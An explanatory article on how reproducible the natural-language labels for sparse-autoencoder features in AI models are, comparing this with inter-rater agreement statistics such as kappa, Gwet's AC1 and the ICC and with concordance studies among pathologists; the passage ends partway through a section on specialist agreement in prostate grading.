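# Reliable Shared Labels for Features Inside AI Models: Lessons from Reproducibility in Pathology

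## What is a feature label, and what would make it reproducible?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Much of this work consists of identifying units inside the model, called features, and giving each one a label, which is a short description in ordinary language. A typical label is "plural nouns", for a feature that becomes active when the model reads words like "dogs" or "equations". Researchers use labels to find features again, compare models and report what a model was doing when it gave some answer. These uses assume that two people who label the same feature will choose roughly the same words, and that those words will lead a later reader to the same feature.

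The "plural nouns" label comes from a set of several hundred features that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand for a project on sparse feature circuits. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found this label on 101 of those features, across two language models (Google's Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M), many layers, and several kinds of component. The annotator qualified some of these labels in notes that mention, for example, "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages". In one note, the annotator restricted the label mainly to prepositional phrases but doubted whether the restriction was real.

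Suppose a second analyst, with a different model and set of features, wants to use this label, perhaps to repeat an experiment in which someone switched off the plural-noun feature. The analyst cannot tell from the two-word label which of the 101 features the experiment used, which texts the annotator looked at, or whether "police" and "scissors" count. Looking up the feature by its number will not work either, because of how researchers obtain features.

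### Activations, neurons and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, often hundreds or thousands long. These numbers are called activations. A neuron is a hidden unit in one part of a layer, called the MLP block, and has one activation for each token.

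Individual neurons can be hard to label because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes it as part of the evidence that convinced much of the field. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons puts unrelated concepts on the same neuron because they interfere little with each other. On that view, labels should go on directions, which are patterns across many neurons, and someone has to find the directions before labeling them.

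The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active features drawn from a large set. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the usual equations. An encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a code $h$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then turns the code back into an approximation of the original activations:

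$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D = b_D + \sum_i h_i d_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_D$, is its decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds when it is active. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second penalizes feature activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The decoder vectors have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the second term without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking $h$ and lengthening the vectors. The resulting code is mostly zeros. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used SAEs with up to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time. The full set of features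 in one trained SAE is its dictionary.

The SAE's training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and has no term for meaning. Doing well on it does not guarantee that the SAE recovers any particular structure, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. Quite different dictionaries can therefore do about equally well, and which one training produces depends partly on the random starting weights, which are set by a number called the seed.

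Some differences between dictionaries trained with different seeds are trivial, such as the order of their features. Swapping features 12 and 4,000 in a dictionary, along with their encoder and decoder weights, leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so a feature's number carries no information outside its own dictionary. The harder problem is that a feature in one dictionary may have no close counterpart in another.

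Since October 2026 researchers have been arguing again about whether dictionaries are needed at all. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, now holds that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the early image model that much of the original work relied on. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in one recent language model have either a single role or one clearly dominant role. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. On the other side, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number,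 about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

Neurons would have one clear advantage for shared labels because they are part of the model. Two analysts studying the same model would have the same neurons without having to match them, and the SAE's seed wouldn't matter. This advantage doesn't extend to analysts studying different models.

### How a label gets written and scored

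Automated labeling began in May 2023 with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, and then to score the descriptions. According to OpenAI's summary page of the same title, a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or roughly one in 300, received a description that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4 did worse than human labelers.

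Researchers now label SAE features with a procedure that has the same outline, and Paulo and colleagues built a widely used open version of it. They first run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they then show 40 short excerpts to a language model, the explainer, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed underneath, and the explainer writes the label. For one feature, the excerpts included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and went on to mention returns and reversals. They estimate that this step costs about $200 per million features, which explains why few people still label whole dictionaries by hand.

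In the last step another language model, the scorer, receives the label together with held-out texts, meaning texts that the explainer did not see. It has to predict from the label alone how the feature behaves on them, and the researchers compare its predictions with the real activations. There are several ways to set this test, and van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four of them:

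- **Detection:** the scorer sorts whole texts into those that activate the feature and those that do not, and the score runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for guessing.
- **Fuzzing:** the scorer sees texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature, with the same scale as detection.
- **Simulation:** the scorer predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.
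- **Purity:** the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the concept in the label, and the score is high if the texts that activate the feature most strongly are the ones that express it.

The tests measure different things. Paulo and colleagues observe that a label can do well on fuzzing and noticeably worse on detection if it names the right words but misses the context they have to appear in. A score of 0.9 therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

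### Where two labels can come apart

Imagine two analysts who think they have labeled the same feature. One has written "plural nouns" and the other "plural nouns in mathematics".

They may not have the same feature. If they trained their SAEs with different seeds, or on different models or layers, one dictionary may contain a general plural feature and the other a specialized one, and both labels may be correct. Van der Ben and colleagues cite earlier work showing that SAEs learn different features across seeds even from identical data. Writing labels more carefully will not remove this kind of disagreement.

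Two labels for the same feature can also differ because the explainers were given different excerpts. Paulo and colleagues found that the most strongly activating excerpts tend to produce concise, specific labels that miss much of what the feature responds to, while excerpts drawn evenly from the whole range of strengths can produce labels too broad to be useful. A feature that responds strongly to plurals in algebra and weakly to plurals elsewhere could easily be labeled "plurals in algebra" with the first method and "plurals" with the second. The choice of corpus also determines which features get a label at all. In one Gemma dictionary of 131,000 features, about 15% never became active in 10 million tokens of one web corpus, compared with 1% when the team used text closer to the SAE's training data.

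Labelers also have to choose between evidence about what activates a feature and evidence about how it affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that pushes the model toward the word "John" after a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and after one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Someone labeling the neuron from its outputs would probably have put John first. The hand-made annotations mix the two approaches. "Plural subjects" describes an input and "promotes plural verbs" describes an effect, and a single feature could plausibly receive either label.

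Even when the feature and the evidence are fixed, the label can vary with the explainer. A different language model may describe a different pattern in the same excerpts, and so may the same model on a second run. The label also depends on the instructions. Van der Ben and colleagues ask for one or two sentences by default and for at most ten words in one variant, and the shorter form could easily omit a qualification like "mainly in algebra".

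Finally, people can interpret the same label differently. Two people can agree on the label "plural nouns" and still disagree about whether it covers "police". They can also agree about the feature but word the label differently. The annotations contain both "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs", and the wording does not show whether the annotator meant different things by them. The scorer also has to interpret the label, so a low score may mean that the label is wrong or that the scorer interpreted it differently from the explainer.

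Telling these causes apart requires varying one while holding the others constant. Van der Ben and colleagues do this for some of the causes. They use four text corpora, five random draws of ten texts from the hundred that activate each feature most strongly, two explainers given identical texts, and three paraphrases of each label, all with the same scorer. Their design does not include the human reader.

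### The parallel with pathology

Pathologists have had a similar problem for decades. A pathologist looks at a thin, stained slice of tissue under a microscope and assigns it either a named category, such as a type of tumor, or a place on an ordered scale, such as a grade for how abnormal a cancer looks. A colleague may classify the same slide differently, so the patient's treatment can depend on which pathologist examined it.

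Most sources of disagreement about feature labels have counterparts in pathology. The evidence corresponds to the piece of tissue that ended up on the slide and the stain the laboratory used, the explainer to the pathologist, and the reader to the surgeon or oncologist who has to act on the reported diagnosis. The feature itself fits the analogy less well, because a tumor exists before anybody classifies it, while an SAE feature is partly a product of the analyst's training run. Ten analysts who download the same published dictionary are like ten pathologists reading the same slide, but the comparison no longer holds once one of them trains a new dictionary.

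Pathology has also long distinguished reliability from validity. Reliability is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, and statistics such as kappa and the intraclass correlation measure this. Validity is whether the measurement captures what its users think it captures. An explainer that answered "plural nouns" for every feature would be perfectly reliable but useless. Similarly, two pathologists who learned the same mistake from the same teacher will agree with each other when they make it, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

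Early neuron labels had problems with validity. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels as strict claims that a neuron is active on all the texts that refer to a concept and on no others, and that it plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept. Even the most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Getting the same labels on a second run would not have made them valid. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly argue that a feature's recurrence across training runs does not alone show that anyone has understood what it means. Van der Ben and colleagues address only reliability, which they treat as a precondition for any claim of validity. That order seems right, because a score that changes with which ten texts are drawn cannot be strong evidence about the feature.

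A label can be reproducible in two senses. In the narrow sense, someone who labels the same feature again gets an equivalent description, as when a second pathologist rereads a slide. In the wider sense, someone can decide whether a feature that the first annotator never saw deserves the same name, as the analyst with the second dictionary must. Pathologists do this whenever they diagnose a new patient, using written criteria and example images. For "plural nouns", the equivalent would be a set of texts on which any feature with that name must be active, and a set of near misses, perhaps including "police", on which it must be inactive.

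## How is agreement between raters measured, and what do the numbers hide?

Suppose two analysts go through the same 100 features and decide, for each one, whether it is safety-relevant. They give the same answer for 90 of them. Some of those matches would have happened even if neither analyst had looked at the features, because two people who say "no" most of the time will often say "no" together. The usual correction for this is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

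$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, the share of items to which both raters gave the same answer (0.90 in this case). The expected agreement, $p_e$, is the share on which they would match if each of them kept their own rate of saying "yes" but handed out the answers without looking. If one analyst says "yes" to a share $a$ of the features and the other to a share $b$, then

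$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by its largest possible value. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

### Two tables with 90% agreement

In a balanced table, both analysts say "yes" to 45 features and both say "no" to another 45. The 10 disagreements split evenly, so each analyst says "yes" 50 times. Expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

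The table could instead be skewed, with both analysts saying "yes" to only 1 feature, both saying "no" to 89, and the 10 disagreements again split evenly. Each analyst then says "yes" 6 times. Observed agreement is 0.90 and expected agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this pattern in 1990, in a pair of papers titled "High agreement but low kappa". It is now called the prevalence paradox, where prevalence is the share of items that get a "yes". It seems less paradoxical when you look at the individual cells of the table. Each analyst considered six features safety-relevant, which made 11 different features between them, and they agreed on only one. *Reliability and measurement error*, a course text from the University of California, San Francisco, has a starker example, in which two radiologists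 agree on 95% of 200 films but on none of the abnormal ones.

Still, the kappa of 0.11 would have about doubled, to 0.23, if the analysts had agreed on one more "yes" and one fewer "no". The same change in the balanced table leaves kappa at 0.80. Feinstein and Cicchetti also noticed that kappa can rise when the disagreements mostly go one way. If all 10 disagreements in the skewed table go the same way, so that one analyst says "yes" 11 times and the other once, kappa rises to 0.15, although the analysts are now plainly using different standards.

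### Gwet's AC1 and agreement per category

The statistician Kilem Gwet thinks these are reasons to replace kappa. His paper *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) describes kappa as "very unstable and often difficult to interpret". His alternative, AC1, has the same form but a different chance term, $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of "yes" answers from the two raters.

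*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) explains the reasoning behind this term. Gwet imagines that raters are certain about some items and flip a fair coin for the others, so chance agreement comes only from the coin flips, which produce it half the time. Nobody can observe how many answers were coin flips, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the answers are divided, as $4\pi(1-\pi)$. Half of that share is the chance term. In the skewed table nearly all answers are "no", so the estimated share of coin flips is small, expected agreement is only 0.11, and AC1 is 0.89.

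In psychiatric ratings, the choice of coefficient can make a large difference. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a 2013 paper that Gwet co-wrote, reports four pairs of raters who agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and the corresponding AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000.

AI researchers have been making the same switch. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports AC1 next to kappa because kappa dropped to zero on some annotation tasks, and *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) does so because two raters who matched on 13 of 14 models got a kappa of 0.00. This happens when one rater gives the same answer every time, because observed and expected agreement are then equal, whatever the other rater does. (The geospatial paper also lists 0.00 for an attribute on which the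 raters matched on all 14 models, but there the formula gives 0/0.) When the answers barely vary, neither a kappa of zero nor a high AC1 is good evidence of how reliable the raters are, because the ratings haven't tested whether they can tell the items apart.

Vach and Gerke mainly object that $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is the probability that two independent raters with the same "yes" rate will *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as the answers become more lopsided, which is when chance matches become more common. Two analysts who each said "yes" to 6% of features at random would agree on 88.7% of them on average and get an AC1 of 0.87, only slightly below the skewed table's 0.89. In Vach and Gerke's example, where both raters say "yes" to 90% of items and disagree as often as those rates allow, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

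The disagreement is about whether a long run of "no" answers shows that the raters were sure. It may sometimes, but two analysts who barely look at the features will also produce one, and AC1 doesn't distinguish between the two cases. This seems to me a strong reason not to rely on AC1 alone for rare categories, which are often the ones interpretability researchers care about.

Another reply is to report agreement separately for each category, which Cicchetti and Feinstein favored. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, define agreement on "yes" as the number of joint "yes" answers divided by the average number of "yes" answers per rater. For the skewed table, this is 1/6, or 0.17, while agreement on "no" is 89/94, or 0.95. But neither figure corrects for chance. Random answers at the same rates would give about 0.06 and 0.94, so the 0.95 is barely higher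 than chance would produce.

| Measure | Balanced table | Skewed table |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement (kappa) | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on "yes" | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Agreement on "no" | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With this much choice, a researcher could pick the row that looks best. Menzner and Leidner (2026) warn against this in *Multi-Label Agreement*. They recommend fixing the main coefficient in advance, then reporting the raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. For two raters and two categories, printing the four counts would be simpler still, since a reader can compute everything else from them.

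### A case with 97.4% agreement

The skewed table is invented, but published annotation studies contain milder versions of it. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, studied AI agents that look for the cause of failures in cloud software. For each of 500 failures, an annotator drew a graph of how the fault spread between services, and two reviewers independently accepted or rejected the graph. The reviewers agreed on 97.4% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.59.

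The two reviewers accepted 96.8% and 96.6% of the graphs, which is enough to reconstruct the table. Both accepted 477 graphs, both rejected 10, and they split on 13. At least one reviewer rejected 23 graphs, and both rejected fewer than half of these. Agreement on rejection was 0.61, far better than in the skewed table but well below the overall agreement of 97.4%.

These figures also cover only how far the reviewers agreed about a graph that somebody else had already drawn. They might well have drawn different graphs if each had started from scratch. Similarly, judging whether "plural nouns" is an acceptable feature label is much easier than writing a label, and high agreement between two people when judging labels is weak evidence that they would write similar ones.

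### Ordered grades and more than two raters

Cohen's kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad. That is reasonable for unordered categories, but pathologists often use ordered grades, where confusing grade 1 with grade 2 is usually less serious than confusing grade 1 with grade 4.

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) uses data from two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who sorted the records of 149 Winnipeg patients into four classes: certain, probable, possible, and doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for 64 patients (43%), which gives a kappa of 0.21. They were one class apart for another 64 patients, two apart for 17, and three apart for 4. For 33 patients, the Winnipeg neurologist chose "certain" and the New Orleans neurologist chose "probable".

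Weighted kappa gives each pair of classes a penalty $v_{jk}$ and compares the average penalty in the data with the average penalty expected by chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j,k} v_{jk}\, p_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k} v_{jk}\, p_{j\cdot}\, p_{\cdot k}}$$

Here $p_{jk}$ is the share of items that one rater put in class $j$ and the other in class $k$, and $p_{j\cdot}$ and $p_{\cdot k}$ are the raters' overall rates for those classes. With a penalty of 1 for any disagreement, the formula reduces to Cohen's kappa. Linear weights set the penalty to the number of steps between the two classes, and quadratic weights set it to the square of that number. For the Winnipeg patients, linear weights give 0.38 and quadratic weights 0.52. Both values come from the same neurologists' answers, so a weighted kappa means little unless the paper states the weights.

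With three or more raters, researchers usually compute Fleiss' kappa. It compares the average agreement over all pairs of raters with the agreement expected by chance, which is calculated from how often the raters used each category overall. If two of three pathologists choose grade 2 and the third chooses grade 3, one of the three pairs agrees. Korpás, Beke and colleagues (2023), in *Grade Group accuracy is improved by extensive prostate biopsy sampling*, had three pathologists grade 20 prostate biopsies on a five-step scale. All three chose the same grade for 35% of the biopsies, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.29. The standard form of Fleiss' kappa has no weights, so a one-step difference counted as much as a four-step difference, and the 0.29 does not show whether the disagreements were mostly small or large.

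Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It allows missing ratings and any number of raters, and the researcher can define the distance between two answers to suit the task. Its formula is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from pairing answers at random from the whole pool. For plain categories with no missing ratings, it is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. Being able to define the distance is useful for labels, as explained below.

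### Why quadratic-weighted kappa resembles the ICC

When the ratings are numbers, such as scores from 0 to 1, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In its simplest form it divides the variance between items by the total variance:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the items' true values and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of repeated measurements of the same item.

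Suppose repeated scores for the same feature have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.0100 / (0.0100 + 0.0025) = 0.80. If somebody instead selects features whose labels all work about equally well, so that the true scores' standard deviation is only 0.03, the ICC falls to 0.26, even though the measurements are exactly as noisy as before. Conversely, *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain*, a study of brain scans, points out that researchers can raise an ICC by recruiting participants who differ more in age.

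Quadratic-weighted kappa behaves in the same way because it is nearly the same quantity. Write the two raters' answers as numbers $x$ and $y$, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, variances $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$, and covariance $s_{xy}$. The average squared difference between them is

$$s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2s_{xy} + (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2$$

If the raters' answers were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and the other terms would stay. Putting both quantities into the formula for weighted kappa gives

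$$\kappa_{\text{quadratic}} = \frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

If each answer is the item's true value plus an independent error, the two raters' answers share only the true value, so their covariance estimates the variance between items. Half the denominator is then the total variance, including any systematic difference between the raters. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) describes this kappa as equivalent to an estimate of the ICC when there are more than 20 items.

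With only two categories, every distance is 0 or 1 and squaring changes nothing, so ordinary Cohen's kappa is also an ICC. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (1993) shows this for kappa and three related coefficients. In the skewed table, the covariance is 0.0064 and the variance is 0.0564, so their ratio is again 0.11. The prevalence paradox is the same effect as the fall in the ICC when items are similar. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Kraemer and colleagues considered it well known in 2002 that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure in a very homogeneous population.

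The word "reliability" is also ambiguous. Vanbelle and colleagues use "agreement" for how close repeated ratings are to each other, and "reliability" for how well ratings distinguish items despite error. By these definitions, the explainer that answers "plural nouns" every time has perfect agreement but no reliability.

Because the two measures are closely related, a quadratic-weighted kappa for cancer grades can reasonably be compared with an ICC for label scores if the ICC describes single ratings and counts systematic differences between raters as error, which not every version does. An unweighted kappa isn't comparable, as the gap between 0.21 and 0.52 for the Winnipeg patients shows. The choice of items matters just as much. The same pathologists will get a higher figure on slides that range from the mildest to the most severe disease than on borderline cases, and the same is true of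 raters labeling features. Vanbelle and colleagues add the more basic caution that computing a variance for grades assumes equal steps between them, which nobody has established for most grading scales.

### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

Papers almost always describe a kappa value with an adjective, and the adjective nearly always comes from Landis and Koch. They called negative values poor and divided the rest into five bands: slight (up to 0.20), fair (from 0.21), moderate (from 0.41), substantial (from 0.61) and almost perfect (from 0.81). Korpás and colleagues used this scale to describe their kappa of 0.29 as fair.

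Landis and Koch wanted consistent wording for discussing the multiple sclerosis data, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". They did not base the cutoffs on anything, such as how often a given level of disagreement leads to the wrong treatment. In their own example, kappa for the Winnipeg patients is 0.208 to three decimals, which falls in the gap between "slight" and "fair".

Vanbelle and colleagues advise against scales that label kappa values with adjectives such as "fair" or "substantial", because the level of agreement needed depends on the use. They suggest that 0.70 might be enough for checking the heart rates of recreational runners, but not for decisions during childbirth. The adjectives also leave out the uncertainty in the estimate. In their example, three experts classified 33 fetal heart recordings as normal, suspicious or pathological. The unweighted kappa was 0.48,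 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.65, which runs from "fair" to "substantial". Using quadratic weights raises the estimate for the same recordings to 0.70.

Applying the scale to other coefficients makes the problem worse, and Vach and Gerke object specifically to using it for AC1. On that scale, the skewed table would show slight agreement by kappa and almost perfect agreement by AC1.

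### Labels in free text

None of these measures can be calculated directly from free-text labels. Observed agreement requires deciding whether two answers are the same, and free-text labels almost never match word for word. If one analyst writes "plural nouns" and the other "nouns in the plural", an exact comparison records a disagreement. Expected agreement depends on how often each label is used, but most free-text labels occur only once, so their frequencies aren't meaningful. Kappa would be close to zero for nearly any pair of analysts, even two who understood every feature in the same way.

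One solution is to assign each label to a category from a fixed list, such as grammar, topic or computer code. But assigning categories is another rating task, with its own disagreements. Merging categories can also raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. If the categories are very broad, "plural nouns" and "past-tense verbs" both count as grammar and are treated as a match.

Many labels also belong in more than one category. "Plural nouns in mathematics" is about both grammar and a topic, but most standard measures require exactly one category per item. Menzner and Leidner compare sets of categories instead. In one of their examples, three annotators labeled a sentence using a list of 31 kinds of bias. One annotator chose two kinds that neither of the others had chosen, yet average agreement across the list was 89% because all three had left most of the kinds unmarked. Adding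 irrelevant kinds to the list would have raised it further. Krippendorff's alpha gives much less weight to unmarked kinds when it uses a distance based on the overlap between the chosen categories.

The alternative is to have a person or a language model score how similar each pair of labels is, and use one minus that score as the distance in alpha. The score needs a baseline, since labels for unrelated features often resemble each other in style. Suppose two labels for the same feature have an average similarity of 0.80, and labels for different features average 0.60. The observed disagreement is 0.20, the expected disagreement is 0.40, and alpha is 0.50, well below the raw similarity of 0.80. The judge can also make mistakes that matter. A crude similarity score might rate "plural nouns" closer to "singular nouns" than to "words like *dogs*", because the first two labels share most of their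 wording.

If every label is given a detection score, an ICC computed on those scores measures whether features keep their scores from one labeling run to the next. It doesn't solve the matching problem, because two labels for the same feature can both score 0.8 and describe different things.

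## How well do pathologists agree on a diagnosis or grade?

Pathologists mostly choose from a fixed list of diagnoses or grades, so the statistics for fixed categories apply directly. In a typical study, many pathologists read the same slides without seeing one another's answers, and the researchers count how often the answers match.

For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues had 115 pathologists from eight US states each read 60 breast biopsies from a collection of 240, with one slide per biopsy. The pathologists' answers fell into four categories: benign tissue, atypia (abnormal growth that is not cancer but raises the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. The researchers compared the 6,900 answers with the diagnoses of a panel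 of three experts.

| Panel's diagnosis | Same answer | Less severe answer | More severe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – |

Overall, the pathologists matched the panel 75.3% of the time, and the full table of answers gives a kappa of about 0.66. For atypia, though, they disagreed with the panel slightly more often than they agreed. Such disagreements can affect treatment, because a woman with atypia may get yearly MRI scans and preventive drugs, while a woman with DCIS may get surgery and radiation.

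### Is the middle of the scale always the problem?

Disagreements with the panel were concentrated at particular borders between diagnoses. Of the 1,706 answers that differed from the panel's, 54% confused benign tissue with atypia, 29% confused atypia with DCIS, and fewer than 5% confused DCIS with invasive cancer. Researchers often summarize results like these as high agreement at the ends of a scale and low agreement in the middle. This is partly because a pathologist can get atypia wrong in two directions but benign tissue in only one. But DCIS also has a neighbor on each side, and the pathologists did nearly as well on it as on benign tissue.

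Agreement falls even more in the middle categories for skin biopsies. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), 187 pathologists each read 48 biopsies of moles and melanomas from a set of 240. They used an average of 10 different diagnostic terms per slide, and one slide received 18 terms from 36 readers. The researchers therefore sorted the terms into five classes by the treatment each would normally lead to. Class I covers ordinary moles, which need no further treatment, class II moderately abnormal moles, class III severely abnormal moles and melanoma that has not yet invaded, class IV thin invasive melanoma, and class V thicker melanoma. Even after this sorting, two pathologists chose the same class only 55% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.42.

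| Class | Same pathologist, second reading | Another pathologist | Match with expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 77% | 71% | 92% |
| II | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| III | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| IV | 63% | 46% | 43% |
| V | 83% | 77% | 72% |

(The first two columns start from the class that a pathologist chose, and the last starts from the panel's class.)

Chance matches are rarer in class II, because pathologists used it for only 13% of their answers. But correcting for this doesn't remove the dip. The separate kappas for classes I to V, calculated from the published table of paired answers, are roughly 0.54, 0.13, 0.29, 0.34 and 0.68.

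Cervical samples fit the pattern less well. Stoler and Schiffman (2001), in *Interobserver reproducibility of cervical cytologic and histologic interpretations*, compared the original readings with a second, blinded reading for 4,948 smears (kappa 0.46), 2,237 small biopsies (0.46) and 535 larger excisions (0.49). For the tissue samples, agreement was worst on the milder diagnoses, toward one end of the scale. Agreement was no better on the biopsies than on the smears, even though doctors use biopsies to check what a smear has found.

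More recent studies show similar results. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight experts with a median of 34 years' experience diagnose 792 suspicious skin lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. Kappa was 0.70 overall but 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma, where all eight agreed on 10 of 73 cases. For prostate biopsies, the six specialists in *Expected impact of MRI-targeted biopsy interreader variability among uropathologists* (2024) reached a kappa of 0.90 on whether cancer was present, but 0.67 when they also had to separate the lowest grade of cancer from the higher ones.

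### Pathologists disagree with themselves

In the skin study, 118 of the pathologists read the same glass slides again at least eight months later, without being told that they had seen them before. They chose the same class 67% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. Agreement was again lowest for class II. Of the slides that a pathologist first put in class II, 35% went back into class II, 28% moved to class III and 26% to class I. Across all classes, about one in ten second readings was two or more classes away from the first.

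A pathologist's two readings differed for 33% of slides, and two pathologists' readings differed for 45%. If all the pathologists had applied the same standard, two of them would still have disagreed on about 33% of slides, so differences between people seem to account for less than half of the disagreement. This is a rough estimate, because not all the pathologists did the second round and some may have changed their standards in the meantime.

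The same thing happens in other organs. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites self-agreement of 92% for invasive breast cancer, 84% for DCIS and 53% for atypia. In *WHO/ISUP grading of clear cell renal cell carcinoma* (Browning, Colling and Verrill, 2021), three specialists graded 60 kidney tumors twice on glass slides. Their self-agreement kappas were 0.70 to 0.74, but agreement among the three was only 0.45 on the first reading and 0.49 on the second. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the self-agreement kappas are weighted and the other two are not.

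Pathologists can agree with themselves much more often when the question is narrow. To help doctors choose a treatment for lung cancer, they estimate what share of the tumor cells carry a protein called PD-L1. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026) reports that when pathologists in a training course repeated their readings, they landed on the same side of a 1% cutoff 95.9% of the time and of a 50% cutoff 91.4% of the time. They reread the samples on the second day of the course, so they may have remembered their earlier answers.

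### Do specialists agree more?

The best-known comparison comes from prostate cancer, which the Gleason system grades by how far the tumor's glands have lost their normal structure. In *Interobserver reproducibility of Gleason grading of prostatic carcinoma: urologic pathologists* (2001), ten specialists scored 46 biopsies using the version of the system then in use, which ran from 2 to 10. When the scores were merged into four groups, each specialist's kappa with the others was between 0.47 and 0.64.

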